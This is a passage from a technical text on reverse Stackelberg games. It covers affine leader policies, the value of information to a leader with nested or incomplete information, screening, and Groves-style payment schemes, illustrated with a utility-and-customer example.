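If the gain Q is constant, Qᵀg + h is zero for every s only if Qᵀg₀ + h₀ = 0 and QᵀG + H = 0. These are (m + 1)k equations in the nk coefficients of Q, so in general the leader needs at least m + 1 actions.

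The scalar example has one action, one shared reading and therefore one coefficient for two equations. It works only because h happens to be a fixed multiple of g. Suppose the customer also pays a fee of 2k′ for each unit he cuts. The gain then has to be

(1 − β)/β + k′/(βv*),

which changes with the reading.

The leader has more freedom if the gain may also depend on her private reading y. The follower averages over y, so if both the gain and his gradient vary with y, the average of their product contains an extra constant, which she can set by choosing how strongly the gain varies. This lets her satisfy the equation for the constants, and she needs only m actions in general.

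If the gain is linear in the shared reading s, multiplying it by Gs produces squares of s that nothing else in the condition can cancel. Ho and colleagues therefore require u to enter the follower's cost only through a linear term with a fixed coefficient, which makes G = 0. The equations then have a solution whenever that coefficient is nonzero.

| The gain may depend on | Equations | Free coefficients | Leader's actions needed in general |
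|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (m + 1)k | nk | m + 1 |
| her private reading | mk, and k more for the constants | nk, and more on the private reading | m |
| the shared reading, if u enters his cost linearly | (m + 1)k | (m + 1)nk | 1 |

Their first example, with the gain (1 + 3x₂)/b, belongs in the last row. In the second they change the follower's cost so that the effect of u on him depends on the state, which rules out a gain linear in the shared reading. Adding (x₁ − x₂)u to his cost, for instance, leads to the conditions they solve. The gain is

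3 + (3b − 1)x₁/E[x₁²],

where x₁ is the variable that only the leader sees. The 3 offsets the part of his marginal cost that varies with x₂, and the term in x₁ offsets the constant part. This solution exists even at b = 0, because her action now reaches his cost through the state.

These counts restrict only gains that are constant or linear in the readings. If the gain may be any function of the readings, the leader can solve Qᵀg + h = 0 separately for each s, and one action with a nonzero gradient is enough. However, she may need a very large gain at readings where g is close to zero. In the example with the fee, the gain becomes enormous when the planned effort is almost zero, because v* is the denominator. This almost never happens with a state of mean 10 and variance 4, but it would happen often with a state of mean zero.

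### Kinks and dents in the follower's cost

Quadratic costs are smooth and convex, but more realistic costs may be neither. A lack of smoothness can help the leader. Take β = 0 and θ = 7 again, but let the follower's cost be 10|7 − u − v| + v². The plan is still u = 0 and v = 7. At the plan, his marginal cost of effort is 14. Under a gain of Q, each unit of effort closes the gap by 1 + Q units, which lowers his cost by 10(1 + Q). Any gain of 0.4 or more therefore keeps him at the plan.

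Unlike with the squared gap, the region the follower prefers now has a corner at the plan, and many lines touch a corner without entering the region. Groot and colleagues proved that an affine policy always exists for a plan at such a corner when each player has one action. If either player has several actions, an affine policy exists only if at least one direction perpendicular to the region at the corner has a nonzero component in u.

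Nonconvexity usually makes it harder for an affine policy to exist. If the plan lies in a dent in the region, every line through the plan may enter the region. When the leader has a single action, Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2016), in *Optimal Affine Leader Functions in Reverse Stackelberg Games*, require a line (or a plane, if the follower has more actions) that touches the region's convex hull, which is the region with its dents filled in, only at the plan. They give the follower the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with banana-shaped contours, and find some plans in the bend that no affine policy can achieve.

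If the leader has a second action, the outcomes (u₁, u₂, v) are points in three dimensions, where a line can pass by a region that it would have to cross in a plane. The condition is then only that some line through the plan touches the region nowhere else and gives a value of u for every v.

### Limits on the leader's action

A Gaussian state can take any value, and the planned u is linear in the state or its estimate, so any cap on u binds with positive probability. At β = 0.5 the plan is u* = θ/7. If θ has mean 10 and variance 4, a cap of 2 binds when θ exceeds 14, which happens 2.3% of the time, and a cap of 3 binds about twice in a hundred million draws. Even when the plan is within the cap, an affine policy with a nonzero gain exceeds it for some v.

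In the scalar example this does little harm. When the cap U binds, the leader's best plan becomes u = U and v = (θ − U)/(1 + β). She announces a line through this point with the usual gain and cuts it off at U. If β is below 1, the follower still does as planned, because doing less makes her reduce u, and doing more takes extra effort without changing u. With a cap of 2 and the parameter values above, the average loss is 0.001 on an expected cost of 29.7. The exact formula no longer applies, because the expected cost now involves a truncated Gaussian distribution.

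Limits hurt more when they take away her means of punishing a departure. Suppose that she can bring on no less than zero extra generation and no more than the whole shortfall, so that u lies between 0 and θ. Whatever she announces, the follower can play θ/2 and be sure that his cost will not exceed θ²/2. He will follow the plan only if it costs him no more than this, and it costs him 4(1 + β²)θ²/(3β + 2)². The condition becomes

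β² + 12β ≥ 4,

which means that β must be at least 0.325. For such β the affine policy, cut off at 0 and θ, reaches the plan. Below 0.325 no policy does, threats included. At β = 0 the best she can get is about 0.069θ², by having him cut 0.68θ in return for 0.13θ of her own generation. This is still much better than the 0.222θ² she would pay by acting first.

Groot and colleagues note in the 2016 paper that their existence conditions remain necessary when the actions have limits but are no longer sufficient. The policy has to give a permitted u for every permitted v. They also point out that the standard formula for the gain can break a limit that another gain respects. In an example adapted from theirs, the follower's cost is

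(v − 6)² + (u₁ − 1)² + (u₂ − 5)²,

and the plan is u₁ = 0.5, u₂ = 6 and v = 4. The actions must satisfy 0 ≤ u₁ ≤ 5, 0 ≤ u₂ ≤ 16 and 2 ≤ v ≤ 8.

The standard formula has the leader lower u₁ by 0.8 and raise u₂ by 1.6 for each unit of v above plan, which makes u₁ negative once v passes 4.625. The tangency condition only requires that twice the gain on u₂ minus the gain on u₁ equal 4, so she can instead leave u₁ at 0.5 and raise u₂ by 2 for each unit of v. This takes u₂ from 2 to 14 over the follower's whole range. Setting u₁ to zero wherever the formula makes it negative also works in this example, but the policy is then no longer affine.

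## What more information is worth to a leader who knows all the follower knows

Suppose the company could buy a better forecast of the evening's shortfall. The most it should pay is the value of information, which is the leader's lowest expected cost without the forecast minus her lowest expected cost with it. Both costs depend on which policies she may announce. In this section she may announce any reaction policy, affine or not, with or without the forecast.

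### Why a difference of two costs is enough

The value of information to a single decision maker has a standard definition. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) models information as a distribution over the beliefs she may end up with, whose average is the belief she started from. The information is worth her average best payoff at the later beliefs minus her best payoff at the initial belief. This is never negative, since she can always ignore what she learns.

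The value of information is usually harder to assess in games. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives two reasons. A game may have several equilibria with different payoffs, in which case the difference between a player's payoffs with and without the information is not uniquely defined. The other players also react to a change in what one player knows, and their reaction may leave her worse off than if she had learned nothing.

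With nested information, if the leader can reach the leader-optimal outcome, her cost there is unique because her cost function is strictly convex. The follower still responds to new information, but in the way she has chosen, so the two players act as if they were cooperating to minimize her cost. When they learn more, they can still use all their old policies, so her cost cannot rise.

The value of information is an average over what the leader might learn, and a particular reading can raise her expected cost. In the scalar example with β = 2, mean 10 and variance 4, both players plan 2.5 without a reading, and her expected cost is 54. If both then see a reading of 13 with noise variance 1, her expected cost rises to 77.68, because the shortfall is probably larger than she thought. The reading still saves her 2.88, since her expected cost given that reading would have been 80.56 if both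 players had stuck to 2.5. The saving averages 1.6 over all readings, so her expected cost before the reading arrives is 52.4.

### Splitting the leader's problem in two

Write the leader's cost as before,

½uᵀAu + uᵀBv + ½vᵀCv + uᵀMθ + vᵀNθ,

and let s be the reading that both players see and y the new information that only she has. Her best u depends on v, which ties the two actions together. To untie them, let w = u + A⁻¹Bv, which is her action with her adjustment to his effort taken out. In terms of w and v, her cost is

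½wᵀAw + wᵀMθ + ½vᵀC₀v + vᵀN₀θ,

where C₀ = C − BᵀA⁻¹B and N₀ = N − BᵀA⁻¹M. No term contains both w and v, so she has two separate problems. She can choose w using everything she knows, whereas v can depend only on what the follower knows.

In each problem, the best action is linear in the relevant player's estimate of θ. For w it is −A⁻¹M times her estimate, which contributes

−½ E[θ̂ᵀMᵀA⁻¹Mθ̂]

to her expected cost, where θ̂ is the estimate. The better she knows θ, the more her estimate varies with the state: E[θ̂θ̂ᵀ] equals E[θθᵀ] minus the covariance that remains. Doing the same for v gives

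expected cost = cost if both knew θ + ½ tr[MᵀA⁻¹M Σ_L] + ½ tr[N₀ᵀC₀⁻¹N₀ Σ_F].

Σ_L is the covariance of θ given the leader's information, Σ_F is its covariance given the follower's, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If she receives y and he does not, only Σ_L changes. The value of her private signal is therefore

½ tr[MᵀA⁻¹M (Σ(θ|s) − Σ(θ|s, y))].

The derivation does not use the Gaussian assumption, so the formula also holds for other distributions, with the remaining covariance averaged over the possible signals. With Gaussian readings, the remaining covariance is the same whatever the signal turns out to be, so the leader can calculate what a signal is worth before she sees it.

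### What the three factors mean

The matrix M measures how strongly the state θ shifts the marginal cost of her action u, and so how much she would like to adjust u when she learns θ. The matrix A measures the curvature of her cost in u, and so how heavily the adjustment is penalized. The difference of covariances is the reduction in her uncertainty from the signal.

In the scalar example M = −2 and A = 6, so a private signal is worth one third of the variance it removes. If the penalty on the leader's effort were 10u² instead of 2u², A would be 22 and the fraction would fall to 1/11. With no penalty, the fraction would be 1, and her problem would be to estimate a number under squared-error loss. *Value of Information* (2017) gives formulas for that problem, in which perfect information is worth the variance and a partial signal is worth the expected reduction in variance.

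Each further signal of the same quality is worth less than the one before. With variance 4 and noise variance 1, the leader's first private reading cuts the variance to 0.8 and is worth 1.07. A second reading, with independent noise, cuts it to 0.44 and is worth 0.12.

With several state variables, the most valuable one to measure may not be the most uncertain. Suppose the shortfall is θ₁ + 3θ₂, where θ₁ has variance 4, θ₂ has variance 1, and the two are independent. Learning θ₁ privately is worth 4/3, while learning θ₂ privately is worth 9/3 = 3, because a unit of θ₂ moves her action three times as far as a unit of θ₁. If the two were correlated, measuring one would also reveal something about the other, and the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices would account for that.

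### When the follower sees the signal too

If both players see y, then Σ_L and Σ_F fall by the same amount, and the signal is worth

½ tr[(MᵀA⁻¹M + N₀ᵀC₀⁻¹N₀)(Σ(θ|s) − Σ(θ|s, y))].

The added matrix N₀ᵀC₀⁻¹N₀ is positive semidefinite, so a shared signal is worth at least as much to her as a private one. She could always have him ignore it, and when he uses it, she gains from his adjustment of v as well as from adjusting her own action. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* gives the general result that attaching a separate decision problem to an existing one, with payoffs that add, raises the value of any information. Here the attached problem is the choice of v.

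The difference between the two formulas is what the leader gains by sharing her signal. She has no reason to lie about it, since telling the truth gives her the lowest cost that any pair of actions could achieve. To share the signal, she must have it before the follower acts, but a signal she keeps private can arrive later without losing value, because she needs it only when she chooses u. If the company learns the true shortfall after the customer has committed to his cuts, the news is still worth σ²/3. An equally accurate forecast that the company shares in the morning, before he commits, is worth more.

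### The noisy-signal example

In the noisy-signal example of Sanjari and colleagues, where the leader's cost is ru² + q(u + v + θ)² and every variance is 1, the general formula becomes

expected cost = q²/(r + q) × Σ_L + qr/(r + q) × Σ_F,

since her cost would be zero if both players knew θ. At r = q = 1 she pays half of each remaining variance.

| What the players have seen | Σ_L | Σ_F | Leader's cost |
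|---|---|---|---|
| Both see s | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both see s, she also sees s′ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| Both see s and s′ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Both see s, she also learns θ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Both learn θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The leader's own reading of θ is worth 1/12 to her, or 1/6 if she shares it with the follower. Even if she alone learns θ exactly, she gets only half of the possible gain, because her objective also penalizes her own effort and she therefore offsets only half of the imbalance the follower leaves.

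The gap in value between private and shared signals widens as the penalty on the leader's own effort rises. At r = 9 and q = 1, the private signal is worth 1/60 and the shared one is still worth 1/6.

In the table rows where both players have seen exactly the same things, a threat achieves the plan but an affine policy only comes close, as in the scalar example at β = 0. If all four weights are 1 and both players see only s, an affine policy with a gain of 4 and the best constant gives the leader a cost of 0.514 instead of 0.5. The differences in the table are still correct as values of information, but an affine policy may need a large gain to come close to achieving them.

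### The scalar example

Let θ have mean zero and variance 1, and let β = 1. If neither player knows θ, both play 0, and the leader's average cost is the full squared gap, 1. If only she knows θ, she plays u = θ/3 and he still plays 0. Two thirds of the gap remains, and her average cost is 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. If both know θ, her average cost is 0.4. So learning θ herself is worth 1/3 to her, and having him learn it too is worth another 4/15.

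The first of these numbers does not depend on β. The second is 4/(3(3β + 2)), which shrinks as β grows, because the more she minds his effort, the less she wants him to act on the information. A nonzero mean adds 2βz₀²/(3β + 2) to her cost in all three cases and does not change the differences.

The follower may see things differently. If she alone knows θ, his cost is 4/9, or 0.444, whatever β is.

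| β | What his knowing θ is worth to her | His cost if both know θ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.485 | 0.562 |
| 0.5 | 0.381 | 0.408 |
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.313 |

When β is below 5/12, the follower is better off not knowing θ, because once he knows it, the leader can make him do most of the work. She also gains most from telling him θ in these cases.

### Where the follower's cost went

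The formulas above don't contain the follower's cost function. Suppose that at β = 1 his effort cost him 3v² instead of v². The leader would have to raise her gain from 0 to 2 to make him follow the plan, but the plan and her cost would not change. Learning θ together would still be worth 0.6σ² to her.

If the leader cannot react to v and acts first, the value of learning θ together falls from 0.6σ² to 0.52σ² when the cost weight on the follower's effort rises, because she has to take his response rule as given. *LQG Differential Stackelberg Game under Nested Observation Information Pattern* (Li, Marelli and colleagues, 2022) studies a continuous-time game in which the leader sees everything the follower sees but does not react to his action. His cost weights stay in the equations for her optimal control, so nested information alone does not remove them.

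The follower's cost does not affect the value of the information if the leader can reach the leader-optimal outcome both before and after she learns more. The five conditions that guarantee an affine policy (a strictly convex cost for him, an exact view of v, nested information, no limits on u and a nonzero gradient at the plan) are sufficient for this. If a condition fails only before or only after she learns more, the difference between her two costs includes both the value of the information and a change in her power over him. She still needs to know his cost to compute the gain in her policy, even when it does not affect the value of the signal.

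The formula for a private signal survives under much weaker conditions, provided both costs are quadratic. Take any reaction policy that depends on s and v, good or bad, and add to it the correction

−A⁻¹M (E[θ | s, y] − E[θ | s]).

Given s, the correction averages zero, so it only adds a constant to the follower's expected cost, and he acts as before. The leader's expected cost falls by the value in the formula. So even a leader with a badly chosen gain, or none, can get this value from a private signal, as long as the follower does not see her action before he chooses his own. If she was not reaching her plan before, the signal may be worth more, because she can also use it to vary her gain.

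Papavassilopoulos and Tu proved a related result for players who move simultaneously in *Further Informational Properties of the Nash and Stackelberg Solutions of LQG Games* (1985). A player who already knows everything her opponent knows never loses by learning more on her own, and his equilibrium policy does not change. They call her gain a "team-like benefit". The result depends on her knowing everything he knows. In the duopoly that Basar and Ho analysed in *Informational Properties of the Nash Solutions of Two Stochastic Nonzero-Sum Games* (1974), each firm has its own noisy reading of demand, and better information for one firm changes both firms' policies and lowers the other's profit.

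Shared signals can hurt the leader because they change what the follower does. In the scalar example, if the leader acts first, both players learning θ is worth (7 − β)σ²/(9 + β) to her, which is negative when β is above 7. If she can react to v, it is worth (β + 2)σ²/(3β + 2), which is positive for every β.

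## What it costs the leader not to know what the follower knows

So far the leader has known everything the follower knows. Now suppose the customer can see the evening's shortfall θ but the company cannot. The company has to publish its reaction policy knowing only that θ has mean z₀ and variance σ². The information is no longer nested, and the formulas of the previous section no longer give the value of learning θ.

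### Why the three-step method fails

The three steps still produce the policy u = u* + Q(v − v*). But both targets, u* = βθ/(3β + 2) and v* = 2θ/(3β + 2), depend on θ, so a leader who does not know θ cannot carry it out. She has to announce a single function of v for all values of θ.

In a small game from Velicheti and colleagues, each player has two actions, and the state is θ₁ with probability 0.4 and θ₂ with probability 0.6. The leader's cost is 1 if the follower plays his second action and she answers with her second action in θ₁ or her first in θ₂, and 5 otherwise. If she knows the state, she can induce him to play his second action in both states, and her cost is 1. If she doesn't, she has to answer that action the same way in both states, so her cost can be 1 in only one of them. Her best rule achieves this in θ₂, the likelier state, for an expected cost of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6.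 Not knowing the state therefore raises her expected cost from 1 to 2.6 and lowers the follower's from 3 to 2.6. With so few actions and states, the best rule can be found by solving a few linear programs, one for each pair of follower actions (one action per state) that she might try to induce.

The problem is much harder with continuous actions. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games, Part II*, conclude that a leader who lacks some of the follower's information generally cannot compute her global optimum. They add that the control literature avoids this difficulty by making the restrictive assumption that the leader's own action does not enter her cost. The action u is then something like a payment, a case discussed at the end of this section.

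An informed leader's cost is still a lower bound on an uninformed leader's cost. Whatever rule the uninformed leader announces, including threats and other nonlinear rules, play in state θ ends at some pair (u, v), and her cost at any pair is at least 2βθ²/(3β + 2). Averaging over θ gives a lower bound of 2β(z₀² + σ²)/(3β + 2) on her expected cost, or 2βσ²/(3β + 2) when z₀ = 0.

### The mean-feedback policy

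Velicheti and colleagues keep the policy for a known state and put the mean z₀ where θ should be:

u = βz₀/(3β + 2) + ((1 − β)/β) × (v − 2z₀/(3β + 2)).

This is the mean-feedback policy. The follower, who knows θ, answers with

v = 2z₀/(3β + 2) + β(θ − z₀)/(1 + β²).

If θ equals its mean, both players do what the leader wants. Otherwise, for each unit of difference between θ and its mean, v moves by β/(1 + β²) and u moves by (1 − β)/(1 + β²). The leader would like them to move by 2/(3β + 2) and β/(3β + 2), respectively.

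Suppose β = 2 and z₀ = 10, so the policy is u = 2.5 − 0.5(v − 2.5). If the shortfall is 14 one evening, the customer cuts his use by 4.1 units and the company adds only 1.7 units of generation, whereas its ideal is 3.5 from each. Because the gain is negative, the company generates less when the shortfall is large. Its cost is 106.6, compared with 98 at its ideal.

Averaged over θ, the leader's cost is

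2βz₀²/(3β + 2) + σ² (β⁴ + β³ + 2β² − 4β + 2)/(1 + β²)².

Velicheti and colleagues subtract the informed cost and get a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials. The ratio factorises, which makes it easier to read:

extra cost of not knowing θ = σ² (1 + β)(β² + 2β − 2)² / ((3β + 2)(1 + β²)²).

The expression does not depend on the mean z₀. It is zero only where β² + 2β = 2, at β = √3 − 1 ≈ 0.732, and it approaches 2σ² as β falls to zero. When β is near zero, the gain is very large, so the follower needs only a tiny change in v to make the leader close the whole gap, which adds 2u² to her cost function.

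### Why ignorance costs nothing at β = 0.732

To reach the lower bound, the leader has to play u* whenever the follower plays v*. The ratio of u* to v* is β/2 in every state, so the only rule that could work is

u = (β/2)v.

The leader is not free to change her reaction to any value of v. Since θ is Gaussian, every value of v is the follower's planned action in some state, so she cannot tell from v alone that he has departed from the plan.

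If the follower cooperated, this rule would be perfect. His action would reveal θ, and the leader would need no information of her own. But he does not want what she wants. Faced with u = (β/2)v, he plays the action she planned for a state of rθ, where

r = (β + 2)(3β + 2) / ((β + 2)² + 4).

At β = 2 this ratio is 1.6, so he acts as if the shortfall were 60% larger, because each unit he cuts leads to another unit of generation. At β = 1 he acts as if the shortfall were 15% larger, and at β = 0.5 as if it were 15% smaller.

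The follower neither exaggerates nor understates when r = 1, which again means β² + 2β = 2. Then the gain β/2, which translates his action into the right response, equals the gain (1 − β)/β, which gives him the right incentive. The leader's policy is u = 0.366v, which does not depend on θ or z₀ and is right in every state. At any other β, no rule of any kind reaches the lower bound.

### The best affine rule

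Mean feedback is only one of the affine policies available to a leader who does not know θ. Velicheti and colleagues point this out but leave the comparison for later, though the calculation is short.

Write the rule as u = c + (k − 1)v, so that k is one plus the gain, the amount by which the gap closes for each unit of the follower's effort. He answers with v = k(θ − c)/(1 + k²), and the gap that remains is (θ − c)/(1 + k²). If z₀ = 0, the best constant is c = 0, and the leader's expected cost is

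σ² [1 + βk² + 2k²(k − 1)²] / (1 + k²)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives k = 0 or

2k³ + (2 − β)k² − 6k + β = 0.

The largest root of the cubic is the best choice for β below 4. The table gives the leader's cost as a multiple of σ² when z₀ = 0, with the gain in brackets.

| β | She knows θ | Best affine rule | No reaction to v | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.296 (0.34) | 0.375 | 0.440 (1) |
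| 0.732 | 0.349 | 0.349 (0.37) | 0.433 | 0.349 (0.37) |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.409 (0.39) | 0.500 | 0.500 (0) |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.627 (0.53) | 0.750 | 1.040 (−0.5) |

The value of learning θ is the difference between one of the last three columns and the second, depending on which policy the leader would use without learning it. At β = 0.5 it is 0.154σ² for a leader who would otherwise use mean feedback, 0.089σ² for one who would not react at all, and 0.010σ² for one who would use the best affine rule. If the uninformed leader is held to a poor policy, most of the measured value of information comes from replacing that policy, so a value of information for a game like this should be reported together with the policies she was allowed to use.

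No rule can have a lower cost than the value in the second column, so a nonlinear rule can improve on the best affine rule by at most 0.010σ² at β = 0.5 and β = 1, and by at most 0.127σ² at β = 2.

Mean feedback does so badly at β = 2 because its gain has the wrong sign. The gain has two effects. It changes the follower's return on his effort, and it translates his action into a response to the state. When the leader knows θ, only the first effect matters, and the best gain at β = 2 is −0.5. When she does not, a large v also indicates a large shortfall, and so a need for more generation. With a mean of zero, this second effect outweighs the first, and the best gain is +0.53. Her cost under mean feedback is 1.04σ², compared with σ² if the follower knew nothing either and both played zero.

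When β is above 4, the best affine rule has k = 0, which means a gain of −1. The leader then cancels every unit the follower adds, so he does nothing, and her cost is σ². She does not use his knowledge because his effort would add too much to her cost.

### When the mean is not zero

A nonzero mean gives the first job more weight. After the best choice of c, the expected cost is the sum of three terms: the informed cost of the mean, 2βz₀²/(3β + 2); the variance term above; and

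4(βk − 1)² z₀² / ((3β + 2)(1 + βk² + 2(1 + k)²)).

The last term is zero at k = 1/β, the mean-feedback value, and grows as k moves away from it in either direction. It measures how badly the rule performs at the average state. At k = 1 it reduces to the excess cost of acting first, given in the first section, with z₀ in place of θ.

The best k is therefore a compromise between the root of the cubic and 1/β that depends on the ratio of z₀² to σ². At β = 2 the best gain falls from 0.53 towards −0.5 as the mean grows, and it passes through zero when the mean is about 1.9 standard deviations from zero. With z₀ = 10 and σ² = 4, the mean is five standard deviations from zero and the best gain is −0.47. The expected cost is then 54.14, compared with 54.16 for mean feedback and 52 for an informed leader. Mean feedback is therefore a sensible affine policy only if the uncertainty is small compared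 with the mean.

### The unrestricted problem is a screening problem

To find the best rule of any shape, it helps to work with the outcome in each state rather than the rule itself. Economists call this screening, where an uninformed party offers a set of options arranged so that an informed party picks the one meant for him. Here the options are pairs (u, v).

Let s = u + v be the total amount by which the players close the gap, and let W(θ) be the follower's cost in state θ when he responds optimally. If θ rises slightly, his own adjustment has no first-order effect on his cost, because he was already at an optimum. Only the direct effect on the gap remains:

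W′(θ) = 2(θ − s).

This is the envelope condition. Since W is also (θ − s)² + v², differentiating it and comparing the two expressions gives

v v′ = (θ − s) s′.

The left side is half the rate at which his effort cost rises with θ, and the right side is half what he gains from the extra closing of the gap. In addition, s must never fall as θ rises. If s were lower in the higher of two states, the follower would want to swap the pairs in at least one of them. The leader's problem is to minimise

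E[(θ − s)² + 2(s − v)² + βv²]

subject to these two conditions, with a deterrent reaction to any v that no state calls for. Her ideal plan has a gap of βv, so it meets the envelope condition only if β(β + 2) = 2, which is the special value once more.

Velicheti and colleagues leave nonlinear rules for future work, and the constrained problem has no evident closed-form solution when θ is Gaussian. But it does imply that for z₀ = 0 the best affine rule is not the best rule, except at β = √3 − 1. If the leader changes s in one state θ, the envelope condition changes v in every state further from zero. The cost of the change therefore depends on the ratio of the probability beyond θ to the density at θ. For an affine rule to be optimal, this ratio would have to rise in proportion to θ, but for a Gaussian variable it falls.

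The improvement can be large when β is high. Suppose the leader accepts only two actions, +v₀ and −v₀, answers them with +u₀ and −u₀, and threatens an enormous u after anything else. The follower then tells her only whether θ is positive or negative. If she picks u₀ and v₀ to suit the average size of θ, her cost is

σ² [1 − (2/π)(β + 2)/(3β + 2)].

At β = 4 this rule costs the leader 0.73σ², compared with σ² under the best affine rule and 0.57σ² if she knew θ. It beats the best affine rule whenever β is above about 2.3. It is also a threat, so it works badly if the follower cannot hit v₀ exactly.

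### Bending the rule

When the uncertainty is small compared with the mean, a gentler departure from the straight line is enough, and it can be computed. Near the average state, the gap is β times v, so the envelope condition becomes v′ = βs′. The leader can still choose s′, because the curvature of her rule affects how strongly the follower responds to θ. An affine rule has no curvature, so it fixes s′ at 1/(1 + β²). With s′ free, the part of her cost that comes from the variance is

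σ² [(1 − s′)² + 2(1 − β)²s′² + β³s′²],

which is smallest at s′ = 1/(β³ + 2β² − 4β + 3). The extra cost of not knowing θ is then approximately

σ² (β² + 2β − 2)² / ((3β + 2)(β³ + 2β² − 4β + 3)),

and for small σ no other rule, affine or not, does better to this order. At β = 1 this equals the extra cost of mean feedback, so a straight line is already good enough there. At β = 2 it is 0.41σ², compared with 0.54σ².

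For β = 2, z₀ = 10 and σ² = 4, the bent rule is

u = 2.5 − 0.5(v − 2.5) − 0.15(v − 2.5)².

The rule's slope at the plan is the mean-feedback gain. The squared term takes generation away from the customer whether he goes above or below 2.5, so he departs from it less. Numerical integration over θ gives an expected cost of 53.57, which the table compares with the costs of the other rules.

| What the leader does | Expected cost | Value of then learning θ |
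|---|---|---|
| Bent rule | 53.57 | 1.57 |
| Demands v = 2.5 in every state, with a threat | 54.00 | 2.00 |
| Best affine rule | 54.14 | 2.14 |
| Mean feedback | 54.16 | 2.16 |
| Best fixed u, no reaction to v | 57.55 | 5.55 |

The second row is a rule that ignores the follower's knowledge. The leader plays u = 2.5 if he plays exactly 2.5 and u = −10 if he plays anything else, and he complies in all but about two cases in a hundred million. This rule beats every affine rule, which shows how poorly affine rules can use what he knows. In the last row, most of the 5.55 comes from gaining a way to influence him, since a leader who cannot react to v loses 4.55 even when she is sure that θ = 10.

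### Finitely many states

The problem is easier when θ can take only a few values, because the leader can penalize every action other than the few she wants. Let β = 2 and let the shortfall be either 10 or 25. The leader wants v = 2.5 in the first case and v = 6.25 in the second, with u equal to v in both. When the shortfall is 10, the follower's cost is 31.25 if he plays 2.5 and 45.3 if he pretends the shortfall is 25, so he does not pretend. If the leader also threatens to penalize all other actions, she reaches her informed cost without knowing θ. If the two values are 10 and 14, pretending lowers his cost from 31.25 to 21.25, and her plan fails. The plan works only if the higher value is at least 2.2 times the lower one.

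Su, Baldi and De Schutter (2016), in *Optimal Nonlinear Solutions for Reverse Stackelberg Games with Incomplete Information*, turn this into a general numerical method for a follower of unknown type. They first choose one pair of actions for each type to minimise the leader's expected cost, while ensuring that no type prefers another type's pair and that every type does at least as well as by refusing to play. They then look for a function that passes through all these pairs and stays out of the regions that any type would prefer to his own pair. The function is a weighted sum of simple bumps, and the computer has to check it against every possible action of the follower.

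The worked example uses Rosenbrock costs and two follower types, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. Ten Gaussian bumps were nearly enough. With 10 or 15 bumps of another shape, the rule visibly crossed into the region the second type preferred, so a follower of that type would have departed from the plan. The method handles costs that are far from quadratic. It does not directly cover a Gaussian state, because it needs a finite list of types, and a finer list leaves less room between the planned actions.

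A leader might also offer several rules and let the follower choose among them. In the scalar example this adds almost nothing, because she sees v exactly and he can signal his choice through tiny differences in v. It matters when she sees only a noisy result of his action. Alonso Alvarez, Ekren and Huang (2026), in *Principal-agent problems with adverse selection*, study such a case in continuous time, with an agent who has one of two cost types. If each type must be willing to take part after learning his costs, a menu of two contracts is at least as good for the principal as a single contract, under which she has to infer his type gradually from the output.

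### Closing the gap with payments

The leader's ignorance stops mattering if she can also charge or pay the follower money and does not mind how much money changes hands. In the scalar example her cost minus his is

2u² + (β − 1)v².

The unknown θ appears in both costs in the same way and cancels. What remains depends only on the two actions, and she sees both. She can therefore announce u = (β/2)v together with a charge equal to this difference, which comes to

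½(β² + 2β − 2)v².

With the charge added, the follower's total cost is the same as the leader's. He minimises it by playing 2θ/(3β + 2), so her cost equals the informed cost in every state, though she never learns θ in advance. At β = 2 the charge is 3v², which stops him from exaggerating. At β = 0.5 it is negative, a subsidy of 0.375v². At β = √3 − 1 it is zero, which is another way to see why she needs no payments there.

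The idea comes from *Incentives in Teams* (Groves 1973), which considers an organisation whose head allocates something to several units, each run by a manager with private information about it. Managers who care only about their own unit may gain by sending false reports. Groves has the head pay each manager what she expects all the other units to earn, given the reports, less a fixed charge that he likens to the price of a franchise. Each manager's total then rises and falls with the organisation's, so the head does not have to check whether the reports are accurate.

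Suppose the head divides 10 units of a resource between divisions A and B. Division A earns 8x − x²/2 from x units, and division B earns 6y − y²/2 from y units. The split that maximizes total earnings gives A 6 units, and the divisions earn 30 and 16. If A's manager claims that his coefficient is 10 instead of 8, he gets 7 units and earns 31.5, while B's earnings fall to 13.5. If he receives only his own division's earnings, he gains 1.5 by lying. If he also receives B's reported earnings, lying lowers his total from 46 to 45.

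*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) uses a variant in which a manager keeps his own division's profit minus the reported harm that his message does to the others. It shows that telling the truth is then best for him whatever the other managers say. Ho and colleagues use the same device where their three-step method no longer applies. Headquarters adds to A's return the payoff that B's report implies, plus a term that depends only on B's report. This second term does not affect what A says, so headquarters can use it to keep the bonuses within its budget.

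Payments also work when the two costs differ in how they depend on θ. The leader can attach any payment to each v, so the envelope condition no longer ties v to s. In the scalar example, she can bring about any plan in which both v and the total s rise with θ. Harris, Kriebel and Raviv (1982), in *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation*, find that such schemes are optimal for dividing resources within a firm. Headquarters announces a schedule of transfer prices, and each division chooses a price from it, which determines how much the division receives and what it pays.

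### What the payments assume

The argument requires a leader who does not count her payments to the follower as a cost. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* shows that, in a deterministic setting, managers who dislike effort still report truthfully if headquarters maximises profits before deducting their rewards, in which case it treats their effort as a cost to the firm. Simple profit sharing generally fails in that setting.

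If payments do count toward the leader's cost, the result depends on when the follower can refuse. If he must agree before he learns θ, the leader does best to aim for the plan that minimises the sum of the two costs and to divide the gains with a fixed payment. In the scalar example, the total s rises with θ under that plan, so she can carry it out with payments, and not knowing θ still does not raise her cost.

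Not knowing θ does hurt the leader if the follower can refuse her scheme after he has learned θ. Take β = 2 and z₀ = 0. The follower's cost is 0.5θ² under the charge of 3v², compared with 0.299θ² under the best affine rule without payments. A fixed refund of 0.201σ² makes up for the difference on average, so he would accept the scheme before learning θ. Once he knows θ, he would prefer the affine rule whenever θ is more than one standard deviation from zero, which happens 32% of the time.

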